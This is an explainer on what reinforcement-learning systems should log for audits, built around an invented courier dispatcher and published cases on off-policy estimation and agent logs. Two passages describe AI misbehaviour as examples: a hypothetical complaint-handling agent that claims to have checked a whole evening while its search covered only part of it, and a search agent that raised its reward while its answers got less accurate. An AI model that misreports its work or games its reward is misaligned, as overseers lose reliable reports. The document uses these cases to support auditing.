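# Logging reinforcement-learning decisions for explanation, regulatory review and user audits

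## How a reinforcement-learning agent learns, and what its logs usually keep

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score for what followed, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The system develops its decision rule through this process, without anyone writing the rule down. Web companies use reinforcement learning to choose headlines and advertisements, delivery platforms use it to guide dispatch, and AI developers use it to train the language models behind chatbots.

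Because the agent learns its decision rule from feedback, the program code shows little about why the system treated a particular person as it did. Anyone who wants to know has to consult the logs, which are the operator's records of decisions, scores and changes to the system. Engineers keep these logs mainly for training and debugging. Regulators and people affected by a decision need other information, which is available only if someone chose to record it at the time.

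### The learning loop

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard setup. The *agent* is the system that decides, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, takes an *action*, and gets back a *reward*, which is a single number. The *state* is the summary of the situation on which the agent acts, and it is the same as the observation when the observation leaves out nothing relevant. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its possible actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the simple example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature, switches a heater on or off, and earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It switches at random at first, but over many trials it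 learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly wherever a good move pays off late. Learning algorithms therefore aim at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

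In most applications the agent learns the reward only for the action it took. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) points out that an agent that always takes the first option can't find out that the second is better. So the agent has to *explore*, which means sometimes trying an action other than the one that currently looks best. One basic method picks an action at random with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the one that looks best. Some of the logged actions were therefore chosen at random, and someone reading the log later can't explain them by anything specific to the case.

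A *training update* is a change to the parameters, the numbers inside the policy network. A simple method called REINFORCE compares the return that followed an action with an estimate of the return from that state. If the return was higher than the estimate, the update makes the action more probable in similar states; if it was lower, the update makes the action less probable. One update can combine many such experiences, and the resulting parameters don't record which experiences changed them. Some systems update while in service. Others train in separate runs on stored data and use a fixed policy between runs.

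### One decision or a chain of them

The simplest setting with real applications is the *contextual bandit*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The agent sees a context, makes one decision and receives one reward, and the decision does not affect which context comes next. In Slivkins's example, a news website uses a visitor's location and demographics to pick a headline, then records whether the visitor clicks.

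In a *sequential* problem, an action changes the situations that the agent meets afterwards, so a reward may depend partly on an action taken an hour earlier. The order of the log's rows therefore matters, and a reader who looks at one row alone can credit the wrong action with the result. In a bandit problem, one row with the context, action and reward records everything that happened in a decision.

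Training a language model with reinforcement learning resembles a bandit problem. The prompt is treated as the observation, the whole answer as one action, and one reward covers the whole answer. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Third, they optimise the first model against the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the predicted preference with an automatic check, such as verifying a mathematical answer or running code. The problem becomes sequential again when exchanges span many turns.

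### A dispatcher for couriers

Consider an invented delivery platform in one city. When an order comes in, its agent observes where the restaurant is, when the food should be ready, which couriers are free, how far away each of them is and how long each has gone without a job. Its actions are to offer the job to one of those couriers or to hold it for a minute in case a second order from the same street turns up. Once the delivery is over, the platform computes a reward from three components:

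$$r = 0.5\,s + 0.3\,e - 0.2\,c$$

*s* is a speed score between 0 and 1, *e* is the courier's pay per hour, counting waiting time, scaled to the same range, and *c* is 1 if somebody cancelled the order and 0 if not. The weights and all other figures in the example are invented. The problem is sequential because each decision affects later ones. If the agent sends a courier across the river at 18:42, that courier will not be outside the noodle shop at 18:50.

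Three people have an interest in this platform's logs. The developer wants to find faults and decide whether a new policy is better than the old one. The regulator, whose legal powers vary from place to place, wants to know how the system treats couriers as a group and whether the company's account of this is accurate. The courier wants to know why they received no delivery offers for forty minutes on Friday evening while colleagues nearby were carrying orders.

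*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a policy of this kind that the food-delivery company DoorDash runs in production. Its records differ from what the courier might hope for, because the policy does not pick couriers. About three times a minute, it receives three numbers for each store: the count of outstanding deliveries, a measure of courier scarcity, and the median time that couriers wait. It then selects one of five multipliers, from 0.8 to 1.2, which sets how much weight a conventional optimisation program gives to speed when it matches orders with couriers. A low multiplier makes it more attractive to bundle several orders into one trip. The reward comes when the deliveries are complete. It is the negative of a weighted average over a whole region, which combines the time from order to drop-off with the time each courier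 spent beyond what the direct trip would have taken.

For training, Wu and colleagues log the state, action, next state and regional reward for each store in each run. At full rollout this would produce 172.8 million rows a day. They collected about 3.46 million in total, in two rounds of two days each, from 0.5% of regions at a time. In the first round the system chose all its multipliers at random, and in the second it did so half the time.

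Such a row is adequate for training the next policy, which is its purpose. It identifies a store and a run but no courier. It records the reward as a single sum, although the company must have had the two durations to compute it. It has no field for the propensity, the probability with which the policy chose the logged action, which Slivkins treats as an essential part of a decision log. Because the reward is measured for a whole region, the effect of one store's multiplier is mixed with the effects of its neighbours' multipliers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes credit for individual actions noisy.

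Alongside these rows, teams usually keep a curve of rewards or errors during training and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network. DoorDash also tracks the daily distribution of chosen multipliers to alert engineers to sudden shifts. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a preprint on how far trained policies can be audited, Liu (2026) criticises the use of training logs as explanations because they are evidence that a procedure ran but do not describe the behaviour it produced.

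### What a reward curve leaves out

A reader who has only the rewards may be unable to tell apart two policies that treat couriers differently. On Friday at 18:42, the invented dispatcher has two free couriers. Courier A is four minutes from the restaurant and has just finished a job. Courier B is nine minutes away and has been waiting for forty minutes. One policy offers the job to A, and the delivery scores 0.80 for speed and 0.30 for earnings. Another policy offers it to B, and the delivery scores 0.62 for speed and 0.60 for earnings. With no cancellation, both rewards come to 0.49 (invented figures). If the evening goes on like this, the two policies earn the same return and their reward curves are identical. The platform may be indifferent between them, but the choice matters to courier B, who is offered the job only under the second policy.

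Liu makes the same point in general terms and reports a measurement that bears on it indirectly. Liu trained several policies with the same method on CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and varied only the random seed. On 10,000 fresh states, two of the policies chose the same push 51.38 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin-flipping. In 5,000 states of the kind one policy typically visited, that policy split its pushes almost evenly, while the other pushed in a single direction 4,994 times. However, the two policies earned different returns on held-out episodes, with one reaching the maximum of 500 and the other about 131. The result therefore shows, for one pair on a toy task, how differently policies trained by the same method can act. The arithmetic of the courier case is enough to show that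 equal returns can go with different actions.

A total can also rise while something inside it falls. These are invented monthly averages for the dispatcher:

| Month | Speed *s* | Earnings *e* | Cancellations *c* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| April | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

In April, the total reward on the developer's chart rose by more than a tenth. Deliveries were quicker and fewer customers cancelled, but the earnings score fell by 40 per cent. A log that keeps only the total reward would look the same if all three components had improved a little.

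DoorDash's trial of its policy shows, on a much smaller scale, why the separate measures are useful. For two weeks, about 4,000 regions switched at random every two hours between the learned policy and the old fixed weight. Under the learned policy, the average time from a courier's acceptance to drop-off fell by about 1.3 seconds, from 1,163 seconds. Customers' total waiting time rose by about one second, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Wu and colleagues could report both changes because they measured each one separately. They also tracked cancellations as a safeguard, which even a detailed reward log would have omitted because cancellations were not part of the reward.

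Before deployment, the DoorDash team trained policies with different reward weights. They found that more weight on efficiency moved the choices towards low multipliers, and more weight on speed moved them towards high ones. They chose a value that kept the policy from collapsing into either extreme. A reader who does not know the weights can therefore learn little from a reward of 0.48.

### Four questions for a log

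Courier B's complaint about 18:42 raises four separate questions, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

The question *What happened?* covers the facts of the decision: which couriers were free, what the agent observed about each, which courier it offered the job to, and what the outcome was. A decision record, the entry written when the agent acts, can contain all of these facts if it has the right fields.

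A log may be wrong because somebody edited it afterwards, or because of a fault that nobody intended. In one of the ordinary failures that Slivkins lists, business rules override the agent's choice and the log stores the final action as if the agent had picked it. In another, the log keeps only a pointer to a database entry, and the entry changes before anybody looks it up. An auditor would then see B's distance from the restaurant at the time of the audit rather than at the time of the decision.

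Even a complete and truthful record may not show why the agent chose an action. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but differ internally, for example in which features of the observation drive their choices. In the dispatcher example, one policy might pass over B because of the nine minutes, and another because B turned down several offers last week. If more distant couriers also decline more often, both policies can leave identical logs. The difference matters to B because the remedy depends on which policy was running.

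If distance was the reason, the policy must have learned to prefer nearby couriers from earlier feedback, perhaps during a few rainy weeks when long approaches led to late deliveries and poor speed scores. To trace that, an investigator needs the rewards from those weeks and a record of the updates that used them, but the entry for 18:42 contains neither.

Liu makes a similar separation and does not treat a result of one kind as evidence for another. In the CartPole study, for example, the stored record passed every check against what the agents had executed, but the same agents' behaviour on fresh states agreed at roughly the rate of chance. Liu adds that re-running the recorded steps does not recover the gradients, the adjustments that each training update applied to the network. An investigator could confirm every row about courier B in this way and still have no evidence about where the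 preference for nearby couriers came from.

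## What to record when the agent acts

The software that runs an agent can record some details of a decision only when the agent acts. An analyst can compute totals and charts later, but nobody can recover what the policy observed at 18:42, or how likely it was to choose another courier, unless the software stored that information at the time.

The minimum record of a decision has hardly changed in a decade. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) described the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learned contextual-bandit policies for websites and other applications. For each decision, it stored the context, the action, the reward and the propensity. These four items are enough to train a policy and compare it with another. Courier B needs a fuller record because B is asking about a single decision, and parts of the platform other than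 the policy may have affected it.

### The fields

A full entry for the dispatcher's decision at 18:42 might look like this (all values invented):

| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Key | order 7731, decision 2 | Which delivery outcome belongs to this decision |
| Observation | A: 4 minutes away, idle 0 minutes; B: 9 minutes away, idle 40 minutes | Whether the policy had the right facts about B |
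| Permitted actions | offer to A, offer to B, hold | Whether the policy could have picked B at all |
| Chosen action | offer to A | What the policy decided |
| Propensity | 0.70 (B: 0.20, hold: 0.10) | How another policy would have performed |
| Selection | sampled | Whether A was the policy's favourite or won a random draw |
| Policy version | 31 | Which network to load in order to repeat the decision |
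| Override | none; offer reached A's phone at 18:42:03 | Whether the policy's choice is what happened |

The logged observation has to be a copy of the numbers that entered the network. At DoorDash, for instance, each store's policy receives a measure of courier scarcity adjusted for that store. Wu and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the regional figure by the region's median count of available couriers and dividing by the store's own count. An auditor who had only the regional figure would not have the number that the policy received.

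The time of the observation matters too. Netflix uses a learned policy to pick the artwork that represents a title on a member's screen. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that the system makes these choices in a daily batch for each member's 500 or so most relevant titles, then looks them up when a page loads. Data captured at page load could therefore describe the member many hours after the decision. For all other titles, the system uses the artwork that performs best overall, so a useful entry also names the component that made the choice.

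Comparing the candidate actions with the permitted ones shows where an option was removed. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes the Microsoft Virtual Agent, which answers support questions about Microsoft products. Search components propose possible answers, business rules remove some, and the policy picks from the rest. The team logs both the full list of candidates and the options left after the rules, with a version number for each set of rules. Suppose the dispatcher had a rule that excluded couriers with a low customer rating. If the log held only the final options, B would be missing, and an investigator could study the policy for weeks without finding the cause.

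The longer list also helps the operator plan. Karampatziakis and colleagues can estimate the effect of stricter rules from past outcomes. For looser rules, they can find the cases where new options would appear, but the log contains no outcomes for options the old rules forbade.

A *greedy* choice is the option that the policy rates highest, while a *sampled* choice is drawn at random, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The distinction matters to B because a greedy dispatcher would have given B no chance, however narrow the gap between the couriers, whereas the sampling dispatcher in the table gave B one chance in five. The propensity alone does not always show how the choice was made, because software that sometimes picks an option uniformly at random will sometimes pick the highest-rated one that way.

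Agarwal and colleagues made the random draws repeatable. The Decision Service started its random-number generator from the decision's key and the application's identifier, and it stored the identifier of the policy in use. With those items and the observation, an engineer could repeat any decision exactly. The policy needed an identifier rather than just a date because the news site MSN received a new policy every five minutes. The service also recorded the order in which the learner processed events, so engineers could rebuild the policies too. This helped them trace one poorly performing MSN model to a bug that had reset the range of values the model could predict.

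Randomization can fail without anyone noticing. The support bot's designers wanted a user who repeated a question to get the same answer, so they derived the random draw from the user's identifier and the question. An earlier version used an identifier from another system, and that identifier began to arrive empty for a large share of the traffic. Many draws that should have differed then started from the same value, and estimates from the log stopped matching live results. The team now runs statistical tests to detect such failures.

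### Estimating what another policy would have earned

Suppose the regulator asks how the platform would have done if it had always offered the far job, meaning the one with the longer ride to the restaurant. That policy never ran, so the log has outcomes only for the offers the old policy made, and the old policy offered far jobs more often in some areas than in others.

Propensities make it possible to correct for this. Let *x* be the observation, *a* the action and *r* the reward. The old policy chose *a* with probability μ(*a*|*x*), which is the logged propensity *p*, and the new policy would choose it with probability π(*a*|*x*). Write *r̄*(*x*, *a*) for the average reward of action *a* in situation *x*. If an analyst multiplies each logged reward by π/*p*, the expected result in situation *x* is

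$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)$$

The old policy's probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is what the new policy would earn on average in that situation. Averaging over *n* logged decisions gives the *inverse-propensity estimate*:

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

An action that the old policy took one time in ten gets a weight of ten, because it also represents the nine similar decisions in which the policy did something else.

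Here is an invented log of 20 decisions, in which a successful delivery earns 1 and any other result earns 0:

| Area | Decisions | Propensity of far offer | Far offers made | Successes | Successes ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Suburbs | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average over the six far offers is 4/6, or 0.67. This is too favourable because five of the six offers were in the centre, while half of all decisions were in the suburbs. The weighted estimate is (8 + 0)/20 = 0.40. The 14 decisions where the platform offered the near job add nothing to the sum, since the new policy would never make that choice, but they are still included in the denominator of 20.

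The regulator should not put much trust in 0.40 either, because half of it rests on a single suburban offer. If that courier had completed the delivery, the success would have counted as 10 and the estimate would have been 18/20, or 0.90. Small propensities cause this instability. For a policy that always takes one action, with success rate *q* and propensity *p*, each decision contributes a term with variance *q*/*p* − *q*². At a success rate of 0.5, the variance is 0.75 when the propensity is 0.5, 4.75 when it is 0.1, and 49.75 when it is 0.01.

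Karampatziakis and colleagues recommend watching the *effective sample size*, which indicates how many fully informative examples a log is worth for a given question. With *w* for the weight π/*p* of each decision, it is

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the courier case, five decisions have a weight of 2 and one has a weight of 10, so the effective sample size of the 20 decisions is 400/120, or about 3.3. Karampatziakis and colleagues give a worse example, in which the old policy explores in 10 per cent of decisions by choosing uniformly at random among 20 actions. If a new policy agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise acts at random, the effective sample size is one hundredth of the number of logged decisions.

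They replaced that method with one that favours plausible alternatives by ranking the options and giving higher-ranked ones more probability. The resulting estimates were much more stable. They also trained new policies to stay close to the one that had collected the data, which raised the effective sample size as much as fivefold. Both measures suit a developer who makes small improvements. They help less when a regulator asks about a very different policy, because the old policy rarely took the actions that the different one would take. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes the same trade-off in data collection. Concentrating probability on actions with high rewards makes estimates less variable but can leave out actions that a later policy would take.

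When the propensities are large enough, the regulator can use one log to answer many questions. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the margin of error depends on the smallest propensity multiplied by the number of decisions, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies compared. They estimate that evaluating a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 live comparisons. The regulator could also replace the platform's reward with another recorded outcome, such as the courier's hourly pay, and run the same calculation. The result would still be an average over many decisions, so it would not show what B would have earned on Friday.

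### When the estimate fails

The cancellation in the derivation works only if the logged policy gave a positive propensity to every action that the new policy might take. If the dispatcher always offers a job to the nearest courier, no amount of data will show how the others would have done. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias when analysts apply methods that rely on randomness to logs from a deterministic policy. Occasionally the default action reveals the outcome of its alternatives. Microsoft's Azure cloud used to wait ten minutes before acting on an unresponsive machine, so its records showed how much time any shorter wait would have wasted, and Agarwal and colleagues could use them to estimate a 19 per cent cut in wasted time. A courier platform has no such data, because offering a job to one courier doesn't reveal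 how another would have done.

The stored propensity also has to be the one that applied when the agent acted. If the field is empty, an analyst can try to estimate the propensity from past choices, but this is risky. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested this on synthetic logs. Replacing exact propensities with estimated ones damaged the inverse-propensity estimate more than any other fault in the study, and could even reverse the warning from the effective sample size. A *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from a model's predicted rewards and uses the propensities only to correct the model's errors, hardly changed. The synthetic logs contained no propensity below 0.02, so the study does not cover the extreme weights that a real log may produce.

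The estimate also becomes less reliable over time if conditions change. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and did not update it. On the second day it achieved 73 per cent of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46 per cent. Courier routes go out of date more slowly than news, but a log from August would still be a poor basis for estimating results in December.

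For a dispatcher, the most doubtful assumption is that one decision doesn't affect the others. A courier who accepts a far job in the suburbs is no longer available in the centre, so the 0.40 in the example would hold only if the 20 decisions did not affect each other. This is why Wu and colleagues measured DoorDash's rewards over whole regions. In principle, an analyst can treat a chain of decisions as a unit and multiply their weights, but the product soon becomes too large to work with. Ten decisions with a propensity of 0.5 each give a weight of 1,024.

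### How records go wrong

MSN used the Decision Service to choose its lead story, and picked at random in 33 per cent of decisions. Even so, clicks on one part of the homepage were more than 25 per cent higher over two weeks than with the editors' ordering. The publisher Complex saw gains above 30 per cent with the service, and the advertising company TrackRevenue increased its revenue by 18 per cent. Microsoft took these measurements itself, but they suggest that a company can make many decisions at random and still increase clicks or revenue.

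Agarwal and colleagues then used MSN's data to measure how bad records affect performance estimates. They set aside a fifth of a day's decisions for testing, deliberately corrupted the rest, and trained a policy on the corrupted part. With correct records, the performance they estimated during training was always within 5 per cent of the performance on the test data. When they overrode 10 per cent of the actions and recorded the overrides as the policy's own choices, the two figures differed by a factor of 3.0. Deleting users' demographic details gave a factor of 2.4, and replacing a fifth of the browsing histories with default values gave 1.2. The largest factor, 8.7, came from including the chosen action in the observation, where the learner could see it. The exact factors come from one website, but the team had seen all of these faults in real systems.

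Editors at MSN often overrode the policy, sometimes by locking a breaking story at the top of the page. In the courier case, a supervisor might reassign a job from the courier the agent chose to another. A sound record keeps the policy's choice with its propensity and, in separate fields, the final action and the rule or person that overrode the choice. Otherwise, an investigator could blame the policy for a supervisor's decision.

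Karampatziakis and colleagues found that recording overrides was not enough, because the probability of the final action is hard to work out afterwards. They rearranged the support bot so that the essential rules, such as connecting users to a human when they ask for one, limited the options before the policy chose. Many of the old rules were developers' guesses, for example that a step-by-step script is better than a help article, and the team let the policy test them. The policy then ran on every request, and the logged propensity was for the action the user received.

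The reward usually arrives later and through another part of the system, so the key has to link it to the right decision. The Decision Service waited a fixed time for each reward, ten minutes at MSN, and recorded a default such as 0 if none came. Waiting equally long for every action prevents a bias towards actions whose rewards arrive quickly. When Agarwal and colleagues let clicks on the two most popular articles arrive early, training performance was 1.3 times test performance, and 1.7 times with a learner that gave new data constant weight. The same bias could affect the dispatcher, because the reward for a short trip arrives long before the reward for a trip across the river.

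A default of 0 is ambiguous because the customer may have cancelled or the message about the delivery may have been lost. The record should mark the value as a default so that it is not mistaken for a failure by the courier.

A log needs a delivery time because some choices never reach the user. Microsoft sold a product for this kind of learning, Azure Personalizer, which it scheduled for retirement on 1 October 2026. Microsoft's *Defer event activation* explains how an application could request a choice in advance and confirm it only after the user had seen the result. Without confirmation, Personalizer learned nothing from the event, even if a reward came in. With confirmation but no reward, it used the default reward. If B's phone had no signal at 18:20, a log without a delivery time would wrongly suggest that B ignored an offer.

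Karampatziakis and colleagues also advise against sending decision records through the application's diagnostic logs. Developers elsewhere in the company may change a logged property because they think the change is harmless, but it can ruin training or make every later estimate wrong. With a separate channel, the records have an owner who knows what they are for.

### What companies record now

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a production system records the probability of each logged action and corrects for it during learning. Recent accounts from companies show that practice is less uniform.

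Netflix lets a randomised policy choose the artwork for a small share of its traffic and stores the exact propensity of each choice when it serves it. Kong and colleagues consider this the main reason their estimates track live results. The formula printed in their paper is unusable as it stands because it omits the term for the policy under evaluation, and so would give every policy the same score. The tracking is also imperfect: one new model had estimated gains of 2.2 and 1.7 per cent on two kinds of artwork, but a live test found no significant change in the company's overall measure of discovery.

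Pinterest uses a learned policy to weight the predictions that rank its homepage, such as whether a user will save an image. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe an exploration log in which all 49 combinations of weights are equally likely, so every propensity is 1/49. A fixed new policy matches the logged choice in about one row in 49. The team limits the observation to data available at serving time. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a consumer marketplace that randomised push notifications less often. It chose uniformly among five messages in 10 per cent of cases, so each message had a propensity of at least 0.02.

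DoorDash's training rows have no propensity field, but an analyst could reconstruct most of the propensities from how Wu and colleagues collected the data. In the first round, each of the five multipliers had a probability of 0.2. In the second round, if the learned policy always took its top-rated multiplier, that multiplier had a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. The analyst would need to know which round each row came from and have the exact policy version that ran at the time.

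Advertising systems may have no propensity to record. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) explains that at Meta, auctions, audience targeting, caching and business rules change the ranking model's output after it has made its choice, and the log does not capture those changes. The paper describes action propensities in such systems as "typically neither logged nor well-defined". Malmir and colleagues instead train a model to predict clicks and apply it to the advertisements that a new policy would have shown. Where the log contains too few similar cases, they test the new policy live. An outside auditor relying on this method would have to trust the company's click model as well as its log.

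Most of the exact records of propensities come from deliberately randomised traffic, which companies keep small because random choices can make the service worse. A disputed offer would most likely fall outside that traffic, and the platform might have no recorded propensity for it.

### Agents built on language models

Developers now give language models tools to search databases, send messages or make payments. One request can set off a long chain of actions, and an agent may pass part of the work to other agents. Such a system is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and check the agent's decisions and actions, during the run and afterwards. The developer has to build the log for this, and the organisation that deploys the agent has to protect the log and set up alerts.

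For each step, the log should contain the input, the tool call and its parameters, the tool's output and the eventual outcome. It should also include the reasoning trace, which covers how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decision. The software around the model can observe some of these items directly, but others exist only as text the model writes about itself, so the items provide different kinds of evidence.

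| Item | What the software observes | What the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The full text that the model received | Its interpretation of the request |
| Tool call and parameters | The tool's name and the exact arguments | Its reason for the call |
| Tool output | The data that came back | Its summary of the data |
| Outcome | The state of the affected system afterwards | A claim to have finished the task |
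| Division of the goal | That the model wrote a list of steps | That it followed the list |
| Rejected plans | Calls that a filter or a person blocked | Alternatives it considered and dropped |
| Influence of retrieved information | Which documents the input contained | Which of them affected the decision |

Suppose courier B complains through the app and a language-model agent handles the message. The agent searches B's record, finds nothing unusual and replies that it has checked the whole evening. The logged parameters show that the search covered only 17:30 to 18:30, ending twelve minutes before the disputed decision. These parameters are an observation of what the agent did, and they contradict the model's own report. If the log contained only the conversation, a reviewer could not tell from it that the reply was wrong.

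A language model's rejected plans are a weaker record of its alternatives than the dispatcher's list of permitted actions. The dispatcher's software had a complete list of options and a probability for each. A language model can write almost anything, so its log includes an alternative only if the model happened to write it down. The operator can at least record which tools the agent had permission to use. Finding out whether a stated reason for dropping a plan was the real one requires separate tests.

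A propensity exists in principle, because the model generates its text piece by piece, with a probability for each piece. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, which understates the probability of the tool call because many wordings can lead to the same call. If the log also contains the settings that control the random choice of words, an investigator could estimate the probability of the call by running the same input through the same model version many times and counting how often the call occurs.

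An agent's log is itself sensitive because the parameters and inputs it records can include addresses, earnings or passwords. When several agents share a task, the operator of the coordinating layer has to record the same task identifier in all their logs. Otherwise, an investigator may find a payment in one log and the instruction that led to it in another, with nothing to connect them.

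## What to record about the feedback

The decision record for order 7731 ends when the offer reaches courier A's phone. Almost half an hour later, the platform computes a reward for that decision, and this reward partly determines the next version of the policy. The *feedback record* shows where a reward came from, how the software computed it and which version of the reward applied. Without this record, an investigator may find that the dispatcher has come to favour nearby couriers but not be able to tell whether the reward encouraged this.

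### The fields

For the decision at 18:42, a full feedback record might look like this (all values invented):

| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Key | order 7731, decision 2 | Which decision the reward belongs to |
| Measurements | delivered 19:06; A earned 11.40 an hour; no cancellation | Whether the scores follow from the facts |
| Components | speed 0.80, earnings 0.30, cancellation 0 | Which part of the reward favoured the choice |
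| Total and reward version | 0.49, version 7 | Which weights and code produced the total |
| Sources | courier's tap on "delivered"; payroll; order system | Who or what could have got a measurement wrong |
| Rater instructions | none, since nobody rated this delivery | What the company asked people to judge |
| Time | 19:10, 28 minutes after the decision | Whether the reward arrived before the next update |
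| Corrections | none | Whether the policy learned from a figure that later changed |
| Training use | update from policy 31 to policy 32 | Which update the reward could have influenced |

A change in the source of feedback can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose the speed score depends on when the courier taps "delivered". Couriers who tap at the street door then score better than those who tap after climbing the stairs. In the invented monthly averages, the speed score rose from 0.60 in March to 0.80 in April. If the platform had replaced the tap with a location signal on 1 April, part of that rise could come from the new measurement, but a log without a source field would not show that the source had changed.

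*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes six explicit types of human feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. Much other feedback is implicit, and someone has to convert it into a number before an agent can learn from it. If the courier platform counted a repeat order within a week as a sign of satisfaction, the feedback record would need both the repeat order and the rule that gave it a value.

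When a reward model scores a language model's answers, the record of each score has to identify the reward model's version. A separate entry should link that version to the comparisons it was trained on, the instructions the raters received and any rule for discarding votes.

Corrections need their own field because a reward can change after the policy has learned from it. A customer may get a refund the next morning, or payroll may fix a courier's hours. If the platform overwrites the old value, the log will show a reward that the policy never received.

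### A schema for training episodes

Verma (2026) describes a detailed logging schema in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's account of training language models on a small budget. The log has one line per episode, or complete attempt at a task.

| Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the run, training step, sample and dataset | Connect the episode to a saved copy of the model |
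| Hash of the prompt, a short code computed from its text | Spot repeated prompts without storing each one in full |
| Full text that the model produced | Score the episode again if the reward code changes |
| Tool calls, with a digest of the results | Find excessive, invalid or missing searches |
| Total reward and each component | Find out which component the model exploited |
| Measures of correctness | Compare the reward with success at the task |
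| Support from retrieved text, number of queries, repetition | Examine how the agent reached its answer |
| Flags for format errors, parsing errors and cut-off text | Detect failures that raise no alarm |
| Versions of the reward code and the parser | Reproduce an old score |

The schema includes the parser because the reward function had to extract the searches and their results from the model's text. Verma's training software gave the function only that text and the correct answer. An error in the extraction would change a reward component even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

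This schema suits rewards that a program computes at the end of an episode. It has no fields for a rater, the rater's instructions or a delay, and its version number identifies a change to the reward but doesn't explain it. Verma also accepts logging only a sample of episodes during training if the full log is too large, but still logs every episode during evaluation. A sample is enough for an engineer who wants to spot a fault, but it is a poor basis for tracing a behaviour to the experiences that produced it, since most of them would be missing.

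### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Verma's search agent is a language model with 4 billion parameters that answers factual questions by searching a fixed collection of text. Its reward was a sum of five components:

$$R = F + w_G G - w_C C - w_D D - w_V V$$

*F* is the F1 score, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. *G* is a reward for grounding, which means that the answer draws on the retrieved passages. The other three components are penalties for the number of searches (*C*), repeated searches (*D*) and malformed tool calls (*V*), and each *w* is a weight. The agent could earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties even if its answer was wrong.

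Verma tracked exact match, the percentage of held-out questions on which the agent's answer equals the correct one. It averaged about 26.8 per cent at step 500 of training and about 19.9 per cent at step 1,000, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. Grounding stood at about 88 per cent, and the agent made about one query per question. Making only one query keeps the cost component low and rules out repeated queries, so the agent was doing well on grounding and cost while getting fewer answers right. Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot, which does not fit one query per question. The logged components from those episodes could show which account is correct.

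Around step 1,302, the agent's outputs grew too long and training broke down. Verma doubled the length limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416, and Verma concluded that the reward's structure was at fault. A later comparison only partly supports this. A run with an ungated sum performed worse than one with the revised reward described below, but it did not collapse, so something else probably contributed.

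The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain, because Verma does not state how many questions the two percentages are based on. Some evaluations in the same project used about 36 questions per benchmark, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way on a single benchmark. Two evaluations of a later version, each with 500 questions per benchmark, produced averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent for the same model, and Verma could not reconcile them. A log therefore needs to record the test set, the number of questions and the scoring code with each accuracy figure.

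Verma's remedy was to make the other four components depend on correctness:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,\bigl(w_G G - w_C C - w_D D - w_V V\bigr)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*F*)). The multiplier *F*σ(*F*) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.311 when *F* is 0.5, and 0.731 for a fully correct answer. Good behaviour is no longer rewarded when the answer is completely wrong, but an agent that almost never succeeds gets almost no guidance.

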